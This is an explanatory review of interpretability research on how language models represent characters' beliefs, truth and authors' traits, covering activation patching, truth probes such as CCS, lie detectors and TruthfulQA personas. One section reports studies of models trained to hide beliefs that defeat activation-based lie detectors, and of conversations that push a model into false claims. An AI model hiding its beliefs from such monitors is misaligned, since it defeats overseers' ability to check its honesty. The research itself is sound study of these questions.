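2. It copies the tags to the drinks. At layers 33 to 38, the activations for "coffee" contain "second character" and "second object", along with coffee's own tag, "second drink".
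3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their tags to the last token of the prompt, by layer 34.
4. An attention head at the last token matches these two tags with the ones stored at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink". From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token carries this tag but not yet the word.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, another match leads from "second drink" back to "coffee". This time the model retrieves the word itself and gives it as the answer.

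The fourth step is the "binding lookback" and the fifth is the "answer lookback". If the question is about Bob and the cup, the tags are "first character" and "second object". Neither drink has this combination, so the model answers "unknown".

### Testing each step

The researchers tested the steps by copying activations from one story into another, with 80 pairs of stories for each experiment. To test the last two steps, they used an original story in which beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, and another in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the last token's activations from the other story into the original. If those activations contain the word "tea", the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If they contain only the tag "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer".

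After layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently became "beer", which is not the right answer to either story. A model that simply carried the word forward could not produce "beer". The edit also did more than disrupt the model, because the hypothesis predicts "beer" specifically.

Tests of the earlier steps worked similarly. When the researchers swapped the tags stored at the two drinks but left the question unchanged, the model answered with the other drink. Changing the tags at the names and objects had this effect only if the researchers kept the activations for the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the change reached both copies of the tags, so they still matched. The post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B gave similar results.

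This account of the mechanism builds on earlier findings about objects. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt described tags that bind things to their properties, and Qin Dai and colleagues later found tags for order. Prakash and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which a transformer learned to track variables in short programs. Over three phases of training, it moved from shallow rules of thumb to a fully systematic method. The models may therefore use much the same mechanism to remember who filled which cup and which variable has which value.

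### What Bob can see

Because of that similarity, the two lookbacks may have nothing to do with beliefs, since they would work equally well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?" The result is more relevant to beliefs when one character can watch the other. The researchers added two sentences to some stories: "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee.

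The model seems to use a third lookback here. It creates a tag for the sentence about who can see whom, and the question tokens later use a copy of this tag to retrieve information about the character being watched. The researchers compared stories in which one character could observe the other with stories in which they could not. Copying activations from the first kind of story into the second changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Editing only the visibility sentence worked at layers 10 to 23, and editing only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, both places had to be edited, as expected if the tag and its copy have to match at those layers. It is less clear exactly what the model retrieves, but preliminary evidence suggests that it is the observed character's tag.

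Nobody in these stories has a false belief, because each container gets only one drink and a character either knows what it is or has no belief about it. The prompt also states the rules for forming beliefs, so the model does not have to work out that people learn from what they see. To study false beliefs, Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on stories like Noor's. They found similar steps at similar layers, but they could not run all of the tests on these stories and consider the evidence preliminary.

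All three models handled stories with three characters who could not see each other, but none consistently solved such stories when some of the characters could see each other. Many other models failed even with two characters. The base version of Qwen2.5 14B answered 87% of questions correctly when the characters could not see each other, but only 43% when the story specified who could see whom. The post-trained version scored 96% and 91%, respectively. Training on text prediction alone thus taught this model to do most of the binding but not to reliably use information about who could see whom, at least with this prompt.

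### Wording and action

A representation of beliefs should persist when the wording changes, but Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found in 2024 that the success of belief probes depends on how the prompt is written. Prakash and colleagues found that the tag for the right answer played the same role in their own stories and in those like Noor's, but occupied clearly different parts of the activation space. A probe or an edit fitted to one set of stories might therefore fail on the other, even though the model works through similar steps in both.

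Zhu and colleagues used the directions they had found for questions about beliefs on questions about what the character will do next. In Mistral, this raised the score on false-belief stories from 30 to 40, almost the same as the 41 they got with directions fitted to those questions. The directions therefore work on more than one form of question, though the stories came from the same dataset.

Wording also affects people. Trott and colleagues compared endings such as "John thinks the book is in the" with "John looks for the book in the". Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "thinks", and the size of the effect in people was well within the range found across models. A plausible reason is that people often write "he thinks" to suggest that he is wrong. A test with only one wording can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability to infer beliefs,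 but sensitivity to wording does not show that the model lacks a representation of them. Trott and colleagues used both endings for characters who had seen the move and for those who had not, so this cue cannot explain the models' sensitivity to what the character knew.

Another criticism is that a model may state a character's belief correctly without using it to predict the character's behaviour. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 was right about 98% of false beliefs but only 81% of the actions that follow from them. GPT-3.5 scored 69% and 19%, and the first version of Claude scored 82% and 28%. If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, Noor will presumably serve it, but these models often predicted that characters would act on facts they could not know. Hu and colleagues mention a similar finding by Pei Zhou and colleagues for GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

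The gap was much smaller in GPT-4 than in the weaker models, so it may shrink further as models improve. The transferred directions also suggest that models use some of the same information to answer questions about beliefs and about actions. Still, the older models' results show that answering questions about beliefs correctly can be a fairly isolated skill.

### What the tests measure

Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement arises because "having" a theory of mind can mean either giving the same answers as people or arriving at them by the same kind of computation. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it touches its forehead, that counts as evidence that it recognises itself. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would also pass, but that would prove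 neither that the robot recognises itself nor that the test is useless for animals. Kosinski's argument that either models have a theory of mind or the tests are invalid leaves out the possibility that the tests are valid for people but not for models.

Scores will also rise if companies keep adding new test items to the training data, even when the underlying computation stays the same. Failures on altered stories are ambiguous too, because these stories may require more general reasoning as well as theory of mind, and a model may fail at the reasoning.

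The studies of activations answer part of this criticism. A robot with a single rule for red dots would not contain a tag that could be swapped to change its answer predictably. So, at least in simple stories, some models systematically relate characters to what those characters know. Whether people do this in the same way is a separate question, and psychologists disagree about how people do it. Some think people reason from a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. Others think people imagine what they would do themselves, or go directly from visible cues to mental states. A model could represent Noor's belief without matching any of these accounts.

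A more serious limitation is that most of the tests start from a description of what the character saw, whereas Hu and colleagues describe the human ability as inferring mental states from what people do. Zhu and colleagues include this task in their comparison. For example, if Noor goes on to serve the customer from the pitcher, a reader can infer that Noor had not noticed the swap. GPT-4 got both versions right for only 40% of stories, compared with 97% when the text stated what the character had seen. Inferring beliefs from actions is also the task that resembles inferring what a writer believes, since writers seldom list what they have and have not seen.

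## True and false statements

Predicting text well can require predicting false statements, as with the pamphlet by someone who believes the Earth is flat. Still, much of what people write is correct, so information about which statements are true should often help with prediction. Bowman's list includes models' internal estimates of how likely a claim is to be true. It is hard to show that such an estimate is about whether the claim is true rather than whether some writer or speaker would assert it.

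### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they predict a 70% chance. A language model's forecast is the probability it assigns to an answer. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, 2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found them poorly calibrated.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. These estimates were fairly good and improved with model size.

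They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, without reference to a particular answer. The predicted probability rose, as it should, when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint for solving a maths problem. But the predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

A model needs some information about which answers are right to be calibrated. But informed people agree on most test questions, so the probability that an answer is true is close to the probability that a well-informed writer would call it true. A model could therefore be calibrated on these questions by estimating either probability.

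### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in the activations instead of the answers. They wanted a method that works even when a model's output is false, and that needs no labels, since people can only label what they already know. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps:

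1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻).
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". Otherwise, a probe could simply detect which word comes last.
4. Fit a linear probe p, which gives each text a number between 0 and 1, so that the sum of two penalties is as small as possible on average:

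consistency penalty = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence penalty = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency penalty is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would meet this condition, so there is also a confidence penalty, which is small only if one probability is near 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Neither penalty determines which end of the scale means "true", so in their tests Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

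On ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe fitted with labels was right 83.7% of the time.

In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have kept the right answers internally while its output imitated the wrong ones. But they note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the output, so the model's accuracy may have dropped only because the prompt was unusual. Most of the other models answered about as well with the wrong answers in the prompt as without them.

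### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two conditions do not single out truth. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both penalties are zero. A linear probe may not be able to compute every such property from the activations, but the conditions don't favor truth among those it can compute. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness: subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

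Burns and colleagues' own results suggest that the conditions contribute little. When they instead used the direction along which the paired activations differed most, their accuracy was 70.1%, almost as high as with CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS picks up in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probe was meant to detect whether a review was positive or negative, and it did this well on ordinary prompts. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time.

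A second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each review was followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random. Then came the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". CCS and two simpler unlabelled methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion, but not whether the review was positive. A probe fitted with labels still worked well, so the information about the review remained. For a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated the opinion several times.

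In a third experiment, the prompt implied Alice's opinion without stating it. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. The prompt began with three worked examples, in which Alice correctly identified an album but gave the wrong topic for two companies. It explained that Alice is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". A new text followed, with either the line "Alice says 'Choice 1'" or the line "Alice says 'Choice 2'". When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the wrong answer that Alice would give. The probes did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic even for companies.

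These results have other explanations. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the second experiment, the probe might only detect whether the last word matches the one in Alice's opinion. In the third, the final line reports what Alice says. If Alice avoids the word "company", then "Alice says 'Choice 2'" may be true because Choice 2 is the wrong topic. A probe that picks out that sentence could be detecting its truth rather than the topic of the text.

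Under any of these explanations, consistency is not enough to identify what a model knows. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more logical conditions would not solve the problem. Representing the beliefs of various political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can be consistent too.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found a feature that represents truth.

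### The geometry of truth

Fitting a probe with labels prevents it from settling on an irrelevant feature, such as the word "banana", but labelled probes can still fail. Levinstein and Herrmann tested one by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and found that it failed on statements containing "not". A probe that detects whether two things are closely associated would fail in this way, because it would accept both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China".

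Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their experiments with this in mind. They used three sizes of Llama 2 and simple statements that the models were very likely to judge correctly:

- statements about cities, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and their negations;
- statements about what Spanish words mean in English, and their negations;
- comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, half of them with "larger than" and half with "smaller than";
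- pairs of statements about cities, joined by "and" or "or".

The datasets also included more varied statements from earlier studies, and non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. The negated statements help separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.95 for the Spanish translations but −0.89 for their negations.

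To find where the models might represent truth, Marks and Tegmark copied activations from a statement that Toronto is in Canada into one that Chicago is in Canada. Copying those at the end of the sentence made the model more likely to call the false statement true. They then used a very simple probe at that position. If μ⁺ is the average of the activations for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones, the truth direction is

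θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The further a statement's activations lie along θ, the more likely the probe is to classify it as true. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, can give a direction other than θ. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts the direction to cancel that feature out. This may improve classification, but the result is no longer the direction along which true and false statements differ on average.

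### Truth or wording

Garg also tested how well short runs of letters and words predict whether each kind of statement is true. On most of the datasets, these predictions were little better than guessing, but on the number comparisons they scored 97 to 99%. If the first number is in the nineties, for example, "larger than" is nearly always correct. Success within the number comparisons therefore shows very little about the model.

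Garg then applied predictors fitted on one kind of statement to another, as Marks and Tegmark had done with their probes. Guessing gives 0.50:

| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, Llama 2 13B | Probe, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
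| "Larger" | "Smaller" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the probes found something general. Comparisons of numbers share hardly any words with Spanish translations, yet a direction fitted on one separates true from false statements in the other almost perfectly. Probability does not explain the second row either, because probes fitted to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

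In the last two rows, each probe was fitted on statements of a single form. For the 13B model, the direction fitted on "larger than" statements misclassified 93% of the "smaller than" statements. It evidently tracked something that goes with truth in one form and falsehood in the other, such as the first number being large. Fitting on both forms cancels out such cues, so whether a probe finds a general truth direction depends on the statements used to fit it.

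### Making false statements look true

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use these directions. The prompt gave two Spanish translations, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and a third for the model to judge. The researchers added θ to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it from true ones. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements is

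effect = (D for edited false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

An effect of 0 means that the edit changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labeled the edited false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For true statements, the effect measures the opposite change, from true to false.

| Direction from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
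|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

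A direction fitted only on statements about cities could almost completely reverse the models' true-or-false labels for statements about translations. The difference of means usually worked better than the other two methods, although all three classified the translation statements about equally well.

The direction in the last row comes from text that states no facts, but adding it still made false statements look considerably more true to the model. Every statement in this experiment was an ordinary translation, and true ones are nearly always more probable than false ones. Some of the effect may therefore come from making statements seem more probable rather than more true. Repeating the edits on negated translations, where the true statements are usually less probable, would help separate these two effects.

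Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from related properties such as being "commonly believed". For example, nearly everyone who writes about Baghdad says it is in Iraq. A direction that represented what most people would say would give the same results on all of these datasets.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

Truth and what a speaker would say come apart when a model plays a role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with post-training. They added both "Yes" and "No" to each question, recorded the activations at the answer and fitted a linear probe for whether the answer was factual. With φ for the probe's score, a⁺ for the factual answer and a⁻ for the other one, they computed

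margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where the sum runs over all questions q. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe rates the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

The researchers began with a prompt in which the user says that today is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of the real answer to each question. After two examples, the margin for basic science questions was negative. The probe had apparently learned to identify the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. The researchers therefore refitted it with opposite-day prompts among the training examples, so that it had to identify the factual answer in both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

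Next, they ran the model on two existing conversations as if it had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The refitted probe still worked on general science questions after both conversations. But on questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin became negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

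| Questions | No conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% correct | 95% correct (both conversations) |
| Consciousness | 86% correct | 36% correct |
| Chakras | 78% correct | 0% correct |

The label "correct" is debatable for the questions about consciousness, because it is based on the assumption that the model has no subjective experiences. The chakra questions are less open to dispute.

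Lampinen and colleagues think the activations are more likely to reflect the role the model is playing than a change in what it believes. In a script where two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin flipped back and forth depending on whose turn it was. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had almost no effect. A story about a conscious language model had more, but much less than the conversations. When the chakra conversation ended with the model criticising its own answers, the margin moved back considerably but did not become positive.

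The reversal was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change. CCS did worse than the labelled probe, and after a long conversation it often scored below chance even on general facts. The effects of interventions could also reverse. Adding one direction made the model answer "yes" more often to questions about chakras, but after the chakra conversation, adding the same direction made it answer "no" more often. On the consciousness questions, the effect was much the same before and after.

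The study covers only a few conversations. Its main probes also read activations after the answer appears in the text, so they do not show whether the model uses this information to choose an answer.

### Personas and hidden beliefs

Other tests examine lie detectors, which are meant to judge from a model's activations or output whether it is being truthful. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. They then tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the persona's beliefs. Many probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came with the same persona prompt. This comparison is fairer because otherwise a probe might succeed just by detecting the persona.

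Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold beliefs that they hide. The models' written reasoning revealed these beliefs, which also affected their behaviour on tasks outside the training data. When 31 open models were prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, both activation probes did much worse, as did a detector based on the models' output probabilities. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 (0.50 is chance). Part of its advantage comes from the study's design, because Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

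### Whose view a truth direction encodes

The facts, common opinion and a helpful assistant's view all agree on uncontroversial statements, so a probe fitted on such statements might track any of the three. When researchers introduce a speaker who is wrong about some topics, many probes track the speaker's view, at least on those topics.

The model may still represent the facts. In stories like Noor's, Zhu and colleagues could read both the state of the milk and the character's belief about it from the same model. A probe for truth needs similar training data, with speakers who are right about some things and wrong about others, and separate labels for what is true and what the speaker believes. Von Klinski and colleagues likewise call for data in which truth varies independently of other properties. Even a probe that succeeded on such data would not settle whether the model itself believes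 anything. Philosophical criteria for representation, such as Yetman's (2025) in *Representation in large language models*, deliberately leave that question open.

One experiment also gives a reason to expect truth and speakers to be linked. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on artificial text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false statements along a linear direction, which improved its predictions of what came next. The researchers found evidence of the same pattern in language models trained on ordinary text.

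In this setting, information about whether statements are true helps the network identify the kind of text it is processing. If a document contains the claim that the Earth is flat, a later claim in it about the Moon landings is more likely to be false too. To use this pattern, a model has to compare the document's claims with the facts it has memorised, then predict further claims that fit the document even where they contradict those facts. It would need information about both what is true and how reliable the writer is, and a probe fitted on short, accurate statements could pick up either.

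## The unnamed author of a document

To take account of who wrote a review or a pamphlet, a model has to work backwards from the text to the beliefs and aims behind it. In 2022, Andreas argued that language models do this, and divided the idea into two claims about the models of the time:

- C1: While predicting the next word, models sometimes infer rough, incomplete representations of what the producer of the text believes, desires and intends. They sometimes do the same for other people mentioned in it.
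- C2: These representations then influence what the model predicts. They are related to the text it generates in the way that a writer's state of mind is related to what the writer says.

Probes can test C1, and interventions can test C2.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Andreas starts from a standard model of action associated with the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs B about the current state of the world and desires D, which rank possible future states. From these it forms an intention I, and the intention leads to an action. If the action is to write something, the result is an utterance U. With "~" for "is drawn from", text comes about in three steps:

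(B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D)

I ~ p_intention(I | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(U | I)

For example, a pharmacist and the seller of a miracle cure may both believe that the cure is useless. But the pharmacist wants people to be well informed and the seller wants their money, so they form different intentions and write different texts. Andreas distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which carry a lot of information about what it has observed, from its desires, which are independent of those observations but carry a lot of information about what it does.

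A language model's training text contains only the utterances. But if different authors continue a text differently, the best prediction is an average over possible authors. With a for a type of author,

P(next | text) = Σ P(next | text, a) × P(a | text),

where the sum runs over all types, and

P(a | text) ∝ P(text | a) × P(a).

The first factor in the sum is the probability that an author of type a would write a given continuation. The second is the probability that such an author wrote the text so far. Andreas's example is a text that begins by calling rutabagas sentient. Few people believe this, but anyone who does probably has other unusual beliefs. A model that gives such authors more weight will better predict the evidence the text goes on to offer.

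These equations hold for any perfect predictor of text produced in this way. They don't imply that the predictor represents authors internally, since it could in principle store a separate prediction for every possible text.

### An invented encyclopaedia

Andreas first tested the idea in a very simple world with two sets of statements, A and B. A committee writes an encyclopaedia in which each article has a single author and lists statements that author believes. A third of the authors believe the statements in A, a third believe those in B, and the rest, the O-type authors, believe all the statements in both sets, including any that contradict each other.

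Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small recurrent network on them without giving it any information about their authors. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. The network had learned that individual articles are often coherent, even though the encyclopaedia as a whole is incoherent.

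A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles, which supports C1. To test C2, Andreas set the network's starting activations to their average over A-type articles. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

A short calculation, which is not in Andreas's paper, shows how good 98% is. Suppose that A and B have n statements each and none in common, and that each statement is one token, drawn independently. An A-type author writes any given statement from A with probability 1/n, and an O-type author with probability 1/(2n). Every statement from A therefore doubles the odds that the author is A-type rather than O-type, and a single one rules out a B-type author. After k statements from A and none from B,

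P(A-type) = 2^k / (2^k + 1),

which is 67% for k = 1 and 97% for k = 5. The best possible guess is wrong only if an O-type author happens to write five statements from the same set, which has a probability of 2/32. Since a third of the authors are O-type, the best possible accuracy is

1 − (1/3) × (2/32) = 1 − 1/48 ≈ 98%.

Under these assumptions, the probe did as well as any method could with five statements. Inferring the author also helps the network predict the next statement. The first statement is equally likely to come from A or B. After one statement from A, the probability that the next also comes from A is 83%, and after five it is 98.5%.

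The experiment shows that a network can infer a hidden property of a document and use it, but that property could be called "topic" as easily as "belief". The data would be the same if A contained statements about astronomy, B contained statements about cooking, and the O-type authors wrote about both. A network that learns only which statements occur together cannot distinguish an author who believes A from an author whose topic is A. With real text, experimenters can at least try to separate belief from topic.

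### Product reviews

Andreas drew on earlier experiments by other researchers for evidence about intentions and desires. The evidence about beliefs came from the experiment with beakers and text adventures, which cannot distinguish a writer's beliefs from what the text has established.

The evidence about intentions comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews, one character at a time and without the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The researchers classified film reviews from another website with 92.30% accuracy using only a threshold on this unit. Using all 4,096 units raised the accuracy only to 92.88%, so this unit held nearly all of the network's information about whether a review was positive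 or negative.

When the researchers fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote correspondingly positive or negative reviews. One positive sample praised the fit and colour of a pair of trousers, and a negative one complained of an empty package. Andreas interprets the unit as representing one part of the reviewer's intention, the intention to express a certain attitude to the product.

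The simpler explanation is that the unit tracks the tone of the words. A classifier that used only short sequences of words, trained on labelled reviews, scored 91.87% on the same film reviews. The unit closes only about 5% of the gap between that score and perfect accuracy. It is still a discovery that the network learned this without labels, but little of the unit's score needs to be explained by an inference about the author.

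Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which changes during a review, whereas a reviewer's overall verdict should be steadier. The network also sometimes wrote positive sentences when they fixed the unit at its negative extreme. Reviews in which tone and verdict conflict would be a better test. For example, a reviewer might praise an earlier version of a product at length and then advise against buying the new one. If the unit represents the verdict, it should stay negative during the praise once the reviewer has made clear that they won't recommend the new version.

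### A chess player's strength

Chess games allow a test that doesn't involve tone. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained language models on 16 million games people played online. The input was only the list of moves, with no information about the players. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so a model can predict the next move better if it infers how strong the players are.

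After 25 to 35 turns, a linear probe distinguished players with a rating below 1550 from those above 2050 with an accuracy of 90.5%. On an untrained network of the same design, the figure was 69.3%. To test whether the model uses this information, Karvonen subtracted the average activations in weak players' games from the average in strong players' games, and added or subtracted the resulting direction while the model played against a chess program. A second version of the direction came from the probe. The table shows the best results for the larger model:

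| Start of the game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% wins | 72.3% wins | 11.9% wins |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% wins | 43.2% wins | 5.9% wins |

In games that began with random moves, adding the direction raised the win rate by a factor of 2.6. Karvonen suggests that such games look like weak players' games, so the model predicts weak moves even though it can produce better ones. If so, how well the model plays depends partly on whose game it seems to be continuing, much as C2 would predict. Subtracting the direction left more than 98% of the model's moves legal, so it did not simply break the model.

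The probe may partly detect how orderly a position looks rather than how strong the player is, but it is hard to see how a feature for orderliness would make the model win more games from disorderly positions. The result is good evidence that a model can infer a hidden trait of whoever produced a text, although the trait here, playing strength, is an ability rather than a belief, desire or intention.

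### Professor Smith and the conspiracy theorist

For desires, Andreas used *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Larger models generally gave fewer true answers. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while smaller versions described broken glass. When Lin, Hilton and Evans changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. This is probably because larger models are better at predicting what people write, including what they get wrong.

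The researchers then varied the text before the questions. One prompt introduced a Professor Smith, whose instructions were to research each answer carefully and to avoid common myths. Another gave three answers by a believer in conspiracy theories and energy healing. According to Andreas, the share of true answers rose from roughly 38% with the default prompt to 58% with the professor, and fell below 20% with the conspiracy theorist. Lin and colleagues' own figure for the default prompt is 20.4% for the largest GPT-3, the only model on which they compared prompts:

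| Text before the question | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (trivia questions and answers) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Chat between two users | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Start of a blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The professor's instructions also say to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and such a reply counts as true. These replies account for most of the gain. The share of answers that were both true and informative was slightly lower with the professor than with no prompt. The default prompt's score is also artificially low, because the researchers had removed many questions that this model consistently answered correctly with that prompt. On the questions they did not filter this way, the average truth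 score was still much higher with the professor (0.60) than with the default prompt (0.28).

The professor prompt did more than make the model say less. If the model had answered as it does without a prompt and then replaced answers with "no comment" at random until 63.3% were informative, about 16% of its answers would have been true and informative. Lin and colleagues found 21.4%, so the model evidently withheld false answers more often than true ones. This suggests some sensitivity to which of its answers were doubtful, but not that it had been withholding true answers until a prompt described an honest author.

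The conspiracy theorist prompt is better evidence for Andreas's claim. Nearly all answers were informative, as with the default prompt, but the share that were also true fell from 18.2% to 10.9%. Some answers changed on topics the prompt didn't mention, such as money. When asked for investments without any risk, the model recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrencies. It may have done so because it inferred what sort of person was writing, or because advice to buy gold often appears on the same web pages as talk of secret elites. Prompting alone cannot show which explanation is right.

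### Truthful personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, developed the idea that a model groups authors by reliability. Encyclopaedias, public health agencies and serious newspapers agree on many facts and write in similar ways. If a model represents them as a group, a "truthful persona", it can apply what it learned about one member to the others, even on topics that member never wrote about.

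They ran TruthfulQA questions through Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, and trained a linear probe to predict whether its answer would be true. At the end of the question, before the model had produced any of the answer, the probe reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%. This was better than guessing, and the score rose as the model processed more of the question. The result also held within five of the six largest topic categories, so topic alone cannot explain it.

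Joshi and colleagues thought the probe probably detected the question's style or a false assumption in it, as in "Why shouldn't you sit close to the television?" Either would be a cue to the kind of text the question comes from, but might also be a cue to the question's difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues had trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, and a model can do that without inferring anything about an author.

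In a second experiment, they trained Alpaca further on true or false answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. The last column shows the results on a different set of misconceptions:

| Further training | True answers, TruthfulQA (automatic) | True answers, TruthfulQA (human judges) | True answers, other misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
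| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |

The training is very unlikely to have taught the model the facts needed for the test. Training on just a fifth of the questions set aside for training produced nearly all of the improvement, while training on ordinary question-and-answer data did not have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training made the model adopt a truthful or untruthful persona that it already represented.

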